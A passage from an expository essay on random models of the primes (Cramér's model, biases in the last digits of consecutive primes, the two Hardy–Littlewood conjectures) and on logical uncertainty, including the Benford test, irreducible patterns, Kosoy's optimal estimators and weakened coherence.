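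Pintz found another fault in Cramér's model, this one in its predicted error for the count of all primes up to x. If each number n were independently counted as prime with probability 1/ln n, the count up to x = 100 million would typically differ from li(x) by about 2,330. The actual difference is 754, and most of that is the steady excess caused by the squares of primes. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, the model's typical error is too large by a factor of at least about √(ln x). Cramér himself had already proved the result about primes needed to show this in 1920.

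Granville's correction does not fix this fault. Pintz proved that it affects every model that starts with a fixed list of candidates containing all the primes and then decides independently whether to include each one, unless nearly everything on the list is prime. The theorem does not apply to the random sieve, because the sieve's choices are not independent. However, the bounds that Banks and colleagues prove on the sieve's errors are too loose to show whether it does better.

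### The last digits of consecutive primes

Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending accounts for a quarter of the primes. If the last digits of consecutive primes were unrelated, each of the 16 possible pairs of endings would make up a sixteenth of the total. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan (2016), in *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes*, counted the pairs among the first 100 million primes, where each would then occur about 6.25 million times.

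| This prime ends in | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

A prime is followed by one with the same last digit about 18% of the time, compared with 25% in a random model. A 9 is followed by a 1 28% more often than the model predicts. These deviations are far larger than Chebyshev's bias. Among the first million primes, the number that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 differs from the number that leave remainder 2 by less than 0.1%.

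After a prime ending in 1, numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come before the next number ending in 1, but this doesn't fully explain why consecutive primes tend not to share a last digit. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan show that gaps shorter than 10 become too rare to account for a bias of the size they predict. A later revision of *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) points to the most common gap, 6, which leads from an ending of 1 to an ending of 7. Among primes up to 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), 7 is the most common ending after 1, with 29.5% of cases, but 3 is close behind with 29.3%.

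Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derive the bias from the *prime k-tuples conjecture*, Hardy and Littlewood's extension of their twin prime formula to any fixed pattern of distances. Two primes with the same last digit are a multiple of 10 apart. Gaps near x average about ln x, so the number of multiples of 10 within reach is proportional to ln x. The conjecture gives each distance a correction factor, like the 1.32 for twin primes. After allowing for the primes 2 and 5, these factors average 1 over all distances, but their total over the multiples of 10 falls short by an amount that grows like ln ln x. The relative shortfall is therefore about ln ln x / ln x. For each repeated ending, the predicted count is

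(li(x)/16) × (1 − (3/2) × ln ln x / ln x − 0.34/ln x + smaller terms).

The bias tends to 0, but extremely slowly. A prime ending in 1 is followed by another with the same ending 18.3% of the time up to 10⁹ and 19.7% of the time up to 10¹². By the leading term of the formula, the count for a repeated ending would still be about 3.5% below an equal share at 10¹⁰⁰, and the gap would drop to 1% only near 10⁴⁵⁰. Equal shares of 25% may well be correct in the limit, though nobody has proved it, but that rule predicts poorly at every size anyone can test. A bettor who relied on it and paid 25 cents for each ticket worth $1 if the ending repeated would have lost about 7 cents a ticket over the first 100 million primes.

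Even the ranking of the pairs by frequency can change late. From 41,231 to about 5.08 × 10¹¹, a prime ending in 1 is followed by one ending in 7 more often than by one ending in 3. Then 3 takes the lead, seemingly for good, as the conjecture predicts. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan suspect that smaller terms missing from their formula explain the delay.

### Two conjectures that cannot both hold

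Primes get rarer as numbers grow, so it seems natural that no stretch of y consecutive numbers should contain more primes than the first y numbers do. This is the *second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture*, which Hardy and Littlewood published in 1923 together with the k-tuples conjecture:

π(x + y) − π(x) ≤ π(y) for all whole numbers x and y from 2 upwards.

*Admissible prime constellations* describes the evidence for a closely related conjecture, from the same paper, as empirical. Half a century after the two conjectures were published, *Primes in intervals* (Hensley and Richards, 1974) showed that at most one of them can be true.

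1. Call a set of distances *admissible* if, for every prime p, its members leave out at least one remainder on division by p. The set {0, 2, 6} is admissible. The set {0, 2, 4} is not, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.
2. By the k-tuples conjecture, every admissible set occurs infinitely often among the primes. That is, for infinitely many n, adding each distance to n gives a prime.
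3. Suppose an admissible set with more than π(y) members fits into a stretch of y numbers. Then infinitely many stretches of that length contain more than π(y) primes, and the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is false.
4. Such sets exist when y is large. Centre the stretch on 0, so that it runs from −y/2 to y/2, and keep the primes and their negatives, apart from the smaller ones. This leaves nearly 2π(y/2) numbers. Because primes are more common among smaller numbers, 2π(y/2) is larger than π(y), by about (ln 2) y/ln²y.

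Step 4 is only a sketch, since one must also check that the set is admissible. According to *Dense Admissible Sets*, Hensley and Richards proved a surplus of (ln 2) y/ln²y, apart from a relative error that vanishes as y grows. Computer searches have since found an admissible set of 447 numbers in a stretch of 3,159, while there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. Replacing π(y) with the larger 2π(y/2) doesn't save the conjecture either, because *Dense admissible sequences* reports admissible sets that exceed this bound.

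Nobody has found a stretch of numbers that violates the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, yet most number theorists expect one to exist. The k-tuples conjecture makes exact predictions about twin primes and several kinds of prime triples, and extensive counts support them. The second conjecture has no comparable argument behind it. It compares every stretch with the one at the start of the number line, where the sieve strikes out remainder 0 for every prime, and step 4 shows that this choice of remainders does not leave the most survivors. The absence of known counterexamples is also expected under the k-tuples conjecture, because by its formula the first stretch of 3,159 numbers with 447 primes should lie somewhere between about 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁸.

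In *On the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture*, Chahal, Elma and colleagues (2026) narrowed the range in which a counterexample could lie. They checked all pairs with x + y below one million. They also proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the inequality holds for large x whenever y, the smaller of the two numbers, is at least slightly more than √x ln²x / 4π. This result doesn't rule out the expected counterexamples, in which y is in the thousands and x has at least 175 digits. The result also implies that exceptions make up a vanishing share of all pairs up to a limit X as X grows. So the conjecture probably holds for almost all pairs but not for every pair.

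### Discredited or corrected

These cases could support the argument that random models deserve little trust. For almost fifty years mathematicians believed Cramér's model about primes in short intervals, and it was wrong. Granville raised its prediction for the largest gaps by 12% by adding a well-known fact, and someone who can choose which facts to add can influence the answer. Hardy and Littlewood were uneasy about such arguments from the start. They had already noticed the cutoff problem that Pólya later studied, and they wrote that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

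A sceptic then has to explain why the corrected estimates are so accurate. The k-tuples formula gives the number of twin primes up to 10¹⁰ to within 0.005%. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derived a formula from it that gives the counts for pairs of last digits of consecutive primes up to 10¹² to within about 2.5%, even though some of those counts are 23% away from equal shares. Neither formula has a constant fitted to the counts. Hardy and Littlewood reached the k-tuples formula by the *circle method*, a technique from analysis that does not start by treating the primes as random.

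Another view is that the failures show how to correct the method. In Maier's case the cause was a single omission. Pintz points out that someone with a corrected model could have applied Buchstab's 1937 theorem to it, expected the irregularities in short intervals, and then looked for a proof. Nobody did so for almost half a century, probably because mathematicians corrected the model only where its errors were obvious and trusted averaging to remove the rest. Defenders of the method also have to accept Pintz's other result, that no amount of correction will rescue a model whose choices remain independent, and they have no test for whether the list of corrections is complete.

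The evidence favours correcting Cramér's model, but more strongly for some kinds of claim than for others. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the model is right about almost all intervals of the lengths Selberg considered, but it goes wrong when a prediction has to hold for every one of them. The largest gap between primes up to x is an extreme case, since it depends on the single emptiest stretch. The estimate of 1.12 ln²x for this gap also relies on an unproved belief about which remainders leave the fewest survivors, and the known gaps do not yet support the estimate. It deserves much less confidence than the formula for twin primes, even though both come from the same kind of reasoning.

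## When a frequency is the right probability for one case

In an example from Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), a friend sees the number plate 7614829 on a passing car and offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Betting that it is prime is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 11, or 9.1%. About 6.3% of numbers of this size are prime. Among those that are odd and not multiples of 3 or 5, as this one is, the share is about 23.7%. (Kosoy rounds 6.3% down to 6% and gets 22%.) Both frequencies are correct, but they lead to opposite decisions. The number is also a multiple of 271 (it equals 271 × 28,099), and no multiple of 271 above 271 itself is prime.

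Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, so someone who wants to get its probability from a frequency must first choose a class. Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, and philosophers call it the *reference class problem*. They usually raise it as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations, including the one based on degrees of belief, have versions of it too.

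*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates a metaphysical version of the reference class problem (which class gives an event its one true probability?) from an epistemic version (which class should a person use?). In arithmetic the metaphysical version has a trivial answer, because the facts alone could only give a case a probability of 0 or 1. An answer to the epistemic version still needs an argument because, as *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* points out, the only necessary relation between frequencies and degrees of belief is that both obey the laws of probability.

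An older rule is to use the smallest class that is known to contain the case and whose frequency is known. *Objective Probability* (2013) states this rule for non-mathematical sentences, but the rule also gives a sensible answer for the number plate, 23.7% rather than 6.3%. It gives no answer when two classes overlap, neither contains the other, and nobody knows the frequency in the overlap. It also doesn't help someone who has counted only some cases and must decide whether a narrower class has a different frequency or the few cases counted in it differ by chance.

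### The betting argument

Nothing in arithmetic happens by chance, so the case for using a frequency as a probability has to come from the reasoner's situation. Someone who prices bets on many statements needs a policy for those they cannot yet tell apart.

1. A reasoner sets a price for a ticket on each statement in an endless sequence, before there is time to compute whether the statement is true. The ticket pays $1 if it is.
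2. An opponent sees each price and buys a ticket, sells one or passes. The opponent has time to do some computing, but not enough to settle the statement.
3. In every endless subsequence that the opponent can pick out in the time available, the share of true statements tends to p.
4. Suppose the price is infinitely often at least 1 cent too low, compared with p. The opponent buys only those tickets. By premise 3 a share p of them pays out in the long run, so the average gain is at least about 1 cent a ticket and the total grows without limit. If the price is infinitely often too high, the opponent sells instead.
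5. So the reasoner's prices must tend to p. At a price of p, no such opponent makes a lasting average profit.

Premise 3 is the most important because it rules out patterns that an opponent could exploit. If true and false statements alternated, half would be true, but an opponent could buy only the tickets on true statements, at 50 cents each, and win every time. Premise 2 excludes opponents who already know the answer, since they can beat any uncertain reasoner.

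The argument doesn't determine any single price, because a reasoner could set absurd prices for the first million tickets and lose only a limited amount. To apply p to one statement, the reasoner must also judge that nothing they can work out in time sets it apart from the others. In the number-plate example, someone who can only do mental arithmetic may be in that position after testing 2, 3 and 5. Someone with time to try 271 is not, so 23.7% is reasonable only for the first person.

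*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) similarly concludes that, in statistical prediction, making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, but that statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. It also warns that no one can find or verify a condition on every possible way of dividing up the data with finite data and computation. Premise 3 requires less, because it covers only the subsequences that someone can pick out quickly.

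### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact condition under which a sequence's long-run frequency p is the right credence for a single term. The condition is that no subsequence the reasoner can quickly pick out has a different frequency. A sequence that meets it is *pseudorandom for the reasoner*, even though computation fixes every term.

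Their main example uses an arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow means a power, so 3↑k = 3ᵏ. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

3↑ⁿ1 = 3, and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

3↑3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of powers containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Its last digit is easy to find, because every number in this sequence ends in 7, but Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

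*Benford's law* is the observation that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. For powers of 3 it is a theorem. The first digit of 3ᵐ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of m × log₁₀3 is below log₁₀2. Since log₁₀3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as m grows, so the share of them below log₁₀2 approaches log₁₀2 ≈ 0.30103. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 begin with a 1.

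Each 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3, so log₁₀2 ≈ 0.30103 is a natural credence for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program passes the *Benford test* if, working within a time limit, it assigns these statements credences that tend to log₁₀2 as n grows.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, explains why the test concerns a whole sequence. A program that searches through all proofs will eventually give any provable statement a credence of 1, so its behaviour on one statement in the limit shows little about how well it guesses. Testing its guesses requires asking it harder and harder questions as it gets more time. In a later version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say that if a question belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, a quick guess should be close to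 0.25.

### Why not Ackermann numbers?

An earlier version of the test, in a post from the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn. These also grow extremely fast, but some of their first digits are obvious, because if n is a power of 10, A(n) is too, so it begins with a 1.

Only seven of the first million values of n are powers of 10 (counting 1), so they don't affect the overall frequency. If the other cases follow Benford's law, the share of 1s still tends to 0.30103. But the right credence at n = 1,000 is 1, and a reasoner who answered 0.30103 would be ignoring a quick check. The earlier test therefore had to require two answers, 1 for the powers of 10 and log₁₀2 for the rest. Switching to 3↑ⁿ3 removed the known exceptions.

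### Irreducible patterns

A program could pass the Benford test by printing 0.30103 every time. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program that finds the right frequency on its own for any sequence that has one, so they had to define which sequences do.

Number all the statements of set theory φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and choose a time limit T(N) for work on statement N. Let S be an infinite set of these numbers. A program must be able to recognise the members of S within the time limit, and the standard axioms of set theory must prove or disprove every statement in S. Now let W be any program that picks out some of the members of S within the time limit. Write r(m, W) for the share of provable statements among the first m that it picks. Then S is an *irreducible pattern with probability p* if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of statements W picks,

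|r(m, W) − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m,

where k(W) is the length of W in bits.

The four parts of the bound have different jobs.

- **√m** allows for ordinary sampling error. The share of heads in m coin tosses typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√m.
- **√(log log m)** is needed because the bound must hold at every m, not just at one chosen in advance. By the *law of the iterated logarithm*, the error in an endless series of tosses exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√m infinitely often, but stays within some multiple of √(log log m)/√m. The extra factor grows extremely slowly, from about 1.6 at a million to 2.3 at 10¹⁰⁰. (For m = 2 the double logarithm is negative, so m starts at 3.)
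- **k(W)** allows for luck in the choice of program. There are about 2ᵏ programs of k bits, and some will pick out mostly true statements by accident. A program can even contain a list of true statements, but a longer list makes a longer program, and the bound loosens accordingly.
- **c** covers unusual runs near the start. It has to be the same for every program and every m.

With the Ackermann numbers, if a short program picks out the powers of 10, the frequency among them is always 1. The difference from 0.30103 stays at about 0.7 while the right-hand side shrinks to 0, so no choice of c works.

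The required rate also excludes some sequences that have a limiting frequency. One consists of the statements, for each prime ending in 1, that the next prime also ends in 1. After 100 million primes, the proportion of true statements is still 6.5 percentage points below the probable limit of 25%, while the bound without c and k would allow a difference of about 0.03 points. If the formula of Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan is right, the bias shrinks too slowly for the bound to hold with any constant.

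### Why a random sequence passes

A definition of "looks random" is useful only if real coin tosses satisfy it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses made each statement provable with probability p, the result would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The proof must handle infinitely many programs at once.

1. Take one program. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that its largest error, measured in units of √(log log m)/√m, is finite. So for any small ε there is a level that it exceeds with probability at most ε.
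2. To exceed slightly more than twice that level, the error must first pass the level and then grow by as much again. The later tosses are independent of the earlier ones, so the probability is at most ε². Each further doubling squares the probability again.
3. Group the programs by length, from 2ˡ bits up to 2ˡ⁺¹. A group contains at most 4 to the power 2ˡ programs. Since the bound is proportional to length, each of them breaks it with probability at most ε to the power 2ˡ.
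4. The probability that any program breaks the bound is therefore at most 4ε + (4ε)² + (4ε)⁴ + (4ε)⁸ + …. For ε = 1/400 this is about 1%, and a larger c makes it as small as one likes.

The right-hand side cannot shrink any faster, because a real coin would then break the bound even for the program that picks every statement.

Nobody has proved that the Benford statements form an irreducible pattern. The theorem about powers of 3 does not establish even their overall frequency, because the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are so sparse among those powers. Counting can't settle the matter either, because only the first two numbers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, have known first digits, and since c can be any size, no finite set of results could refute irreducibility. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they assume it. They add in a later paper that the choice of sequence matters little, since any sufficiently fast-growing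 sequence that follows Benford's law would serve. A replacement would still need to have no pattern that a quick program could find, and that is usually much harder to prove than a frequency.

### A learner that looks for exceptions

The 2015 algorithm needs no information about which patterns are irreducible. To assign a probability to statement N, it tests every probability P of the form j/N in something like a debate. A critic proposes a class Y that contains the statement, and an advocate answers with another class X that also contains it. The algorithm then counts how many earlier statements in both classes are provable.

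Each class is a program, and only programs of fewer than log N bits take part. If Q is the number of cases counted and F the share that are provable, the score is the larger of

K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)),

where K is the length of a program in bits. A high score counts against P. The advocate therefore looks for a short X for which the frequency in the overlap is close to P. The critic looks for a Y that makes this impossible. The algorithm outputs the P that does best against its most damaging critic.

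The second part of the score comes from rearranging the inequality for irreducible patterns. Suppose a critic's 10-bit program finds a frequency that differs from P by 0.1. If the overlap contains 10,000 cases, this part of the score is only about 0.7. With 100 million cases it is about 59, and the difference no longer looks like luck. The algorithm can therefore decide when to take a narrower class seriously, which the smallest-class rule could not do.

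The counting stops at the first case that a proof search has not settled in time. Skipping that case and continuing would introduce a bias if true statements tended to have shorter proofs than false ones had disproofs, because the settled cases would then contain too many true ones.

To see why the answers tend to p, suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern S, and let Z be the program that recognises S.

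1. *A value of P close to p always has a good defence.* The advocate answers every critic with Z. Whatever Y the critic proposes, the overlap is a quickly chosen part of S, so its frequency is close to p, within the bound. The score therefore stays below a constant C, however large N becomes.
2. *A value that stays away from p eventually fails.* Suppose P differs from p by at least 0.01. Now the critic proposes Z. To keep the score below C, the advocate must use a program shorter than C bits, and there are only finitely many. Any of them that still accepts members of S when N is large overlaps with S in more and more settled cases. The frequency there tends to p, so the difference from P stays near 0.01 while √Q grows, and the score rises above C.
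3. The algorithm chooses the value of P with the lowest score, so for large enough N in S it must choose one within 0.01 of p. The same holds for any other margin.

This theorem is unconditional, but concluding from it that the algorithm passes the Benford test requires assuming that the Benford statements form an irreducible pattern. The theorem also doesn't establish how large N must be for the algorithm to give good answers. The algorithm is far too slow to use. For the millionth statement, the bound on the number of simulations is about 10²⁴.

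The definition also allows the algorithm about N⁴ log T(N) times as much time as the programs that look for exceptions. In principle, a sequence could look random to every program that runs in time T(N) and still be predictable by a program with as much time as the algorithm. The test would then require the algorithm to answer p even though it had enough time to compute a better answer.

### Why scoring whole programs failed

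Garrabrant first tried a method modelled on *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that predicts a sequence using every program that reproduces the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. His version drew programs at random, favouring short and fast ones, until it found one that answered all the settled questions correctly, then used that program to answer the next question.

A post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why there was good reason to expect this to work. If a program gives poor odds on the Benford statements, a second program can answer 1 to those statements with probability log₁₀2 and copy the first program everywhere else. The second program is slightly longer, but its chance of answering all the Benford questions correctly grows without limit relative to the first program's, so it should eventually beat the first.

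The method is flawed because it judges a program on all of its answers together. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) constructs a sequence where this matters. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute. To anyone with less time, it looks like a coin toss with a 1/3 chance of being 1. At each even position n, the sequence is f(n). At position 2k + 1, it is 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and 0 otherwise. A program has n² steps to give its answer at position n.

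At position 2k + 1, a program knows neither f(2k + 1) nor f(10ᵏ), so the right probability of a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. By position 10ᵏ, it has time to compute f(2k + 1) but not f(10ᵏ), so the right probability is 1/3. If f(2k + 1) is 0, the correct answers at the two positions are the same, so a program that gives different answers is certain to get one wrong. Programs that copy their earlier guess are more likely to get both right, by a factor of 1.5 or 3 depending on the true bit. If f(2k + 1) is 1, the successful programs reverse their earlier guess instead. The method's probability of a 1 at position 10ᵏ therefore swings between 4/9 and 5/9 and does not converge to 1/3.

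The earlier guess contains no information about f(10ᵏ), so it should not influence the later one. In the discussion under the earlier post, Garrabrant acknowledged that he had not written up a full proof of the failure, and that the method might instead go wrong on the odd positions. Going wrong on either subsequence would be a failure, because both are indistinguishable from coin tosses. The 2015 algorithm avoids this failure because it measures frequencies within classes and never requires one program to have answered every earlier question correctly.

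### Kosoy's version

Kosoy starts from accuracy instead of a search for patterns. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over the questions of that size. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is a fast program P that gives each question x a number P(x), such that for every other fast program Q

average of (P(x) − truth)² ≤ average of (Q(x) − truth)² + ε(k).

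Here the truth is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "fast" means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of k. The error ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any power of k. Kosoy also considers looser error bounds and programs that receive a little outside information for each size.

Because an optimal estimator keeps the average squared error low, its probabilities have to track frequencies. Suppose a quick test picks out a tenth of the questions, and 40% of these are true although P gives each of them 0.3. Changing those answers to 0.4 would lower the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so P would not be optimal. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator is *calibrated*. For example, among the questions to which it gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the share that are true ends up between 0.2 and 0.3, provided such questions are not too rare.

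*Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* connects this to irreducible patterns. It defines a problem as irreducible with expectation α if no fast test can pick out a class whose average differs from α by enough to matter, allowing for the size of the class. It proves that a problem meets this definition exactly when the constant answer α is optimal. The definition covers a family of time limits, each a power of another, which removes the difference between the time allowed to the algorithm and the time allowed to the programs looking for exceptions.

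An optimal estimator can also give different probabilities for different questions, whereas an irreducible pattern has one fixed p. The estimator therefore suits a density such as 1/ln N, which changes with N. The number plate is not quite an example of the theory, because mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primality since 2002, and the optimal estimator for primes would run it. The 23.7% applies to someone who doesn't have time to run the test.

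Kosoy also derives a version of the product rule. If learning whether x has one property gives a fast program no usable information about whether x has another, then under suitable conditions the product of the two estimates is an optimal estimate of the probability that x has both. The presumption of independence applies when no connection between the properties is known, whereas this rule requires that there be no connection a fast program can use. That is a fact about the problem, and it may be very hard to establish. Proving that an estimator is optimal requires ruling out every better fast program. Kosoy's example where 1/2 is the best possible answer relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which have not been proved to exist.

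### Statements the axioms leave open

Irreducible patterns contain only statements that the axioms prove or disprove. In *Benford test with gaps*, Garrabrant considers sequences whose statements look as if a three-outcome die made each one provable with probability p, disprovable with probability q, and otherwise undecidable. He suggests that the credences should end up between p and 1 − q. If a third of the statements are of each kind, any value from 1/3 to 2/3 would be acceptable.

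Garrabrant shows that no program M can always converge to a more exact target, the share of true statements among those that have an answer. That share is p/(p + q), which is 1/2 here. The proof starts from a sequence with a third of each kind, replaces each φₙ with "φₙ, or M gives credences below 3/5 at least n times", and runs M on the new statements.

- If M's credence is below 3/5 only finitely often, the added clause is true in only finitely many cases. Assuming that a false clause leaves the status of φₙ unchanged, the sequence still has a third of each kind in the long run. M should then converge to 1/2, which would put it below 3/5 infinitely often.
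- If M's credence is below 3/5 infinitely often, the added clause is true for every n, and a finite computation proves it. Every statement in the sequence is then provable, so M should converge to 1, which it can't do while returning below 3/5. (The post gives the new frequency as 2/3, but the contradiction is the same.)

Garrabrant knew of no algorithm that met even the weaker requirement. Every method he had for passing the ordinary Benford test stopped counting at the first statement that seemed undecidable, as the 2015 algorithm does. Stopping there protects the frequencies from bias, but it also appeared to prevent the credences from becoming coherent.

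## Consistency among small groups of statements

The 2015 algorithm estimates a statement's probability from how often similar statements were true, and never checks the result against its credences in related statements. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the task of noticing that 90% of similar claims have been true from the task of noticing that A implies B, so that B must be at least as probable as A. Respecting every such relation would take logical omniscience, but a reasoner can apply the laws of probability within a small group of statements whose relations it has noticed.

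### The last digit of the trillionth prime

In the forum post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime and gets a cookie if it is right. The prime is 29,996,224,275,833, but the robot can't work that out in time.

It considers ten claims, "the last digit is 0", "the last digit is 1" and so on, and at first treats them as unexplained labels. Ten labels can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The robot spreads its credence evenly over these, which gives each claim 1/2. Every fact it then proves rules out some combinations, and it shares its credence equally among the rest. (This is the principle of maximum entropy, the most even spread that the known facts allow.)

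| Facts proved so far | Combinations left | Credence in "the last digit is 3" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 50% |
| At least one claim is true | 1,023 | 50.05% |
| No two claims are both true | 10 | 10% |
| The prime is not even | 5 | 20% |
| The prime is not a multiple of 5 | 4 | 25% |

Logic determines how many combinations are left, but it doesn't require the robot to treat them equally. The robot could assign 70% to 1 and 10% each to 3, 7 and 9 without breaking any law of probability. The equal split comes from symmetry, because the robot knows nothing that favours one ending over another. Number theory gives a better reason, which is that the four endings are equally common among primes in the long run. Applying that to a single prime takes a further judgement, as it did with the number plate.

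Treating claims symmetrically can give badly wrong credences when no long-run law supports it. Exactly one of the nine possible claims about the first digit of a power of 3 is true, so treating them symmetrically gives "it is a 1" a credence of 1/9, or 11.1%. By Benford's law, the long-run frequency is 30.1%. Someone who sold tickets for successive powers at 11.1 cents each, with each ticket paying $1 if the first digit is 1, would lose about 19 cents a ticket on average.

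The order of the proofs also affects the robot's intermediate credences. Suppose the robot proves that at least one claim is true, and then proves nine facts of the form "the last digit is not both 3 and 1", "not both 3 and 2", and so on. Only one of the 512 remaining combinations makes 3 the last digit, so the robot's credence in the right answer has fallen to 1/512, or 0.2%. Proving the other 36 exclusions, none of which involves 3, brings it back up to 10%. The post gives an example with three claims, where the credence in one of them goes from 1/2 to 4/7, 2/5, 1/4 and finally 1/3. A robot that revised only its credences in the claims named in each new theorem would miss the last step, so it has to keep track of which claims earlier theorems have connected.

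### What a reasoner can leave out

Small groups are easier to check because the number of possible combinations of true and false doubles with each extra statement. A thousand statements have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but they form only about 166 million groups of three, with eight combinations each.

Checking only small groups saves work, but it can miss conflicts between groups that are each consistent. Suppose a reasoner gives A, B and C a credence of 1/2 each, and is certain that the two statements in each pair differ, meaning that one is true and the other false. Each pair is consistent by itself, but three statements with two possible truth values cannot all differ, so at most two of the three certainties are correct. If the reasoner pays $1 per pair for a ticket that returns $1 if that pair differs, they spend $3 and get back at most $2. Checking all three statements together exposes this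 conflict, but other conflicts appear only in larger groups.

Proposals for weakening coherence differ in what they let a reasoner ignore, but Good's and Hacking's both forbid only the conflicts that a person is in a position to see. Good's 1950 axiom requires equal credences for equivalent statements only after the reasoner has proved them equivalent. Hacking's 1967 version starts from what a person knows, and allows that someone may know A and know "A implies B" without having combined the two.

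The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed his version in 1983 to address a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity implies the extra turning, which greatly strengthened the case for the theory. But under Bayes' theorem, a fact that is already certain cannot raise any credence. Garber answered that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the extra turning. If someone's credence in the theory was 0.3, and they thought this implication had a 50% chance of holding if the theory was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong, learning that it holds would raise their credence to 0.15/0.29, or about 52%.

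To make room for this, Garber treats "A implies B" as a single statement without inner structure, and gives it meaning by requiring the credence in "A, and A implies B" to equal the credence in "A and B, and A implies B". His reasoner must still recognise every truth of propositional logic, meaning every statement that is true because of how "and", "or" and "not" connect its parts. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* objects that this leaves no room for doubt about long, difficult puzzles in propositional logic. Questions about primality can be written as such puzzles. For example, "These binary digits spell two numbers above 1 whose product is 1,000,003" is a long propositional formula about the digits. No choice of digits satisfies it, because 1,000,003 is prime, and Garber's reasoner would have to see that at once.

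In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed *local probabilities*, which obey the laws of probability only within a chosen finite set of sentences. A logical fact affects them only if it can be proved using sentences in the set. The robot's ten claims serve as a similar set. One objection is that the choice of set affects the answer. A robot that considered only "the last digit is 3" and its negation would give each a probability of 1/2. Gaifman accepted that such probabilities change with context.

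Paul Christiano's 2014 algorithm covers the sentences of first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic. MIRI's *New report* on it describes the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while keeping useful inferences and correct updating on evidence. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so a calculator's display can count as evidence about arithmetic, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the weather.

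In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead kept full coherence as the standard and proposed measuring how far a person falls short of it. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they present this as a reply to Savage's remark about betting on a remote digit of π. They build on Bruno de Finetti's version of the Dutch book argument, in which an opponent decides what to buy or sell at the prices a person has posted. The *rate of incoherence* compares the guaranteed loss that the opponent can impose on that person with the size of the bets.

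The usefulness of such a measure depends on what the opponent knows. Suppose someone offers to buy or sell each of the ten $1 tickets on the last digit for 50 cents. An opponent who knows only that exactly one claim is true can sell all ten for $5 and pay out $1, a sure gain of 40 cents a ticket. At 10 cents each, this opponent has no sure gain. But an opponent who knows that the digit is 3 can buy that ticket and gain 50 cents at a price of 50 cents, or 75 cents at a price of 25. By this second measure, the robot's reasoning made its prices worse. The loss per ticket is a sensible guide only when it is based on relations that the reasoner could have noticed.

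| Proposal | What it relaxes | What it still forbids | What it costs to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1950 | Equivalent statements may differ in credence before a proof | A difference after the proof | Finding the proofs |
| Hacking, 1967 | People need not know what follows from their knowledge | Conflicts with what they do know | Checking credences against known facts |
| Garber, 1983 | "A implies B" becomes a separate statement | Any breach of propositional logic | Up to 2ᴺ combinations for N basic statements |
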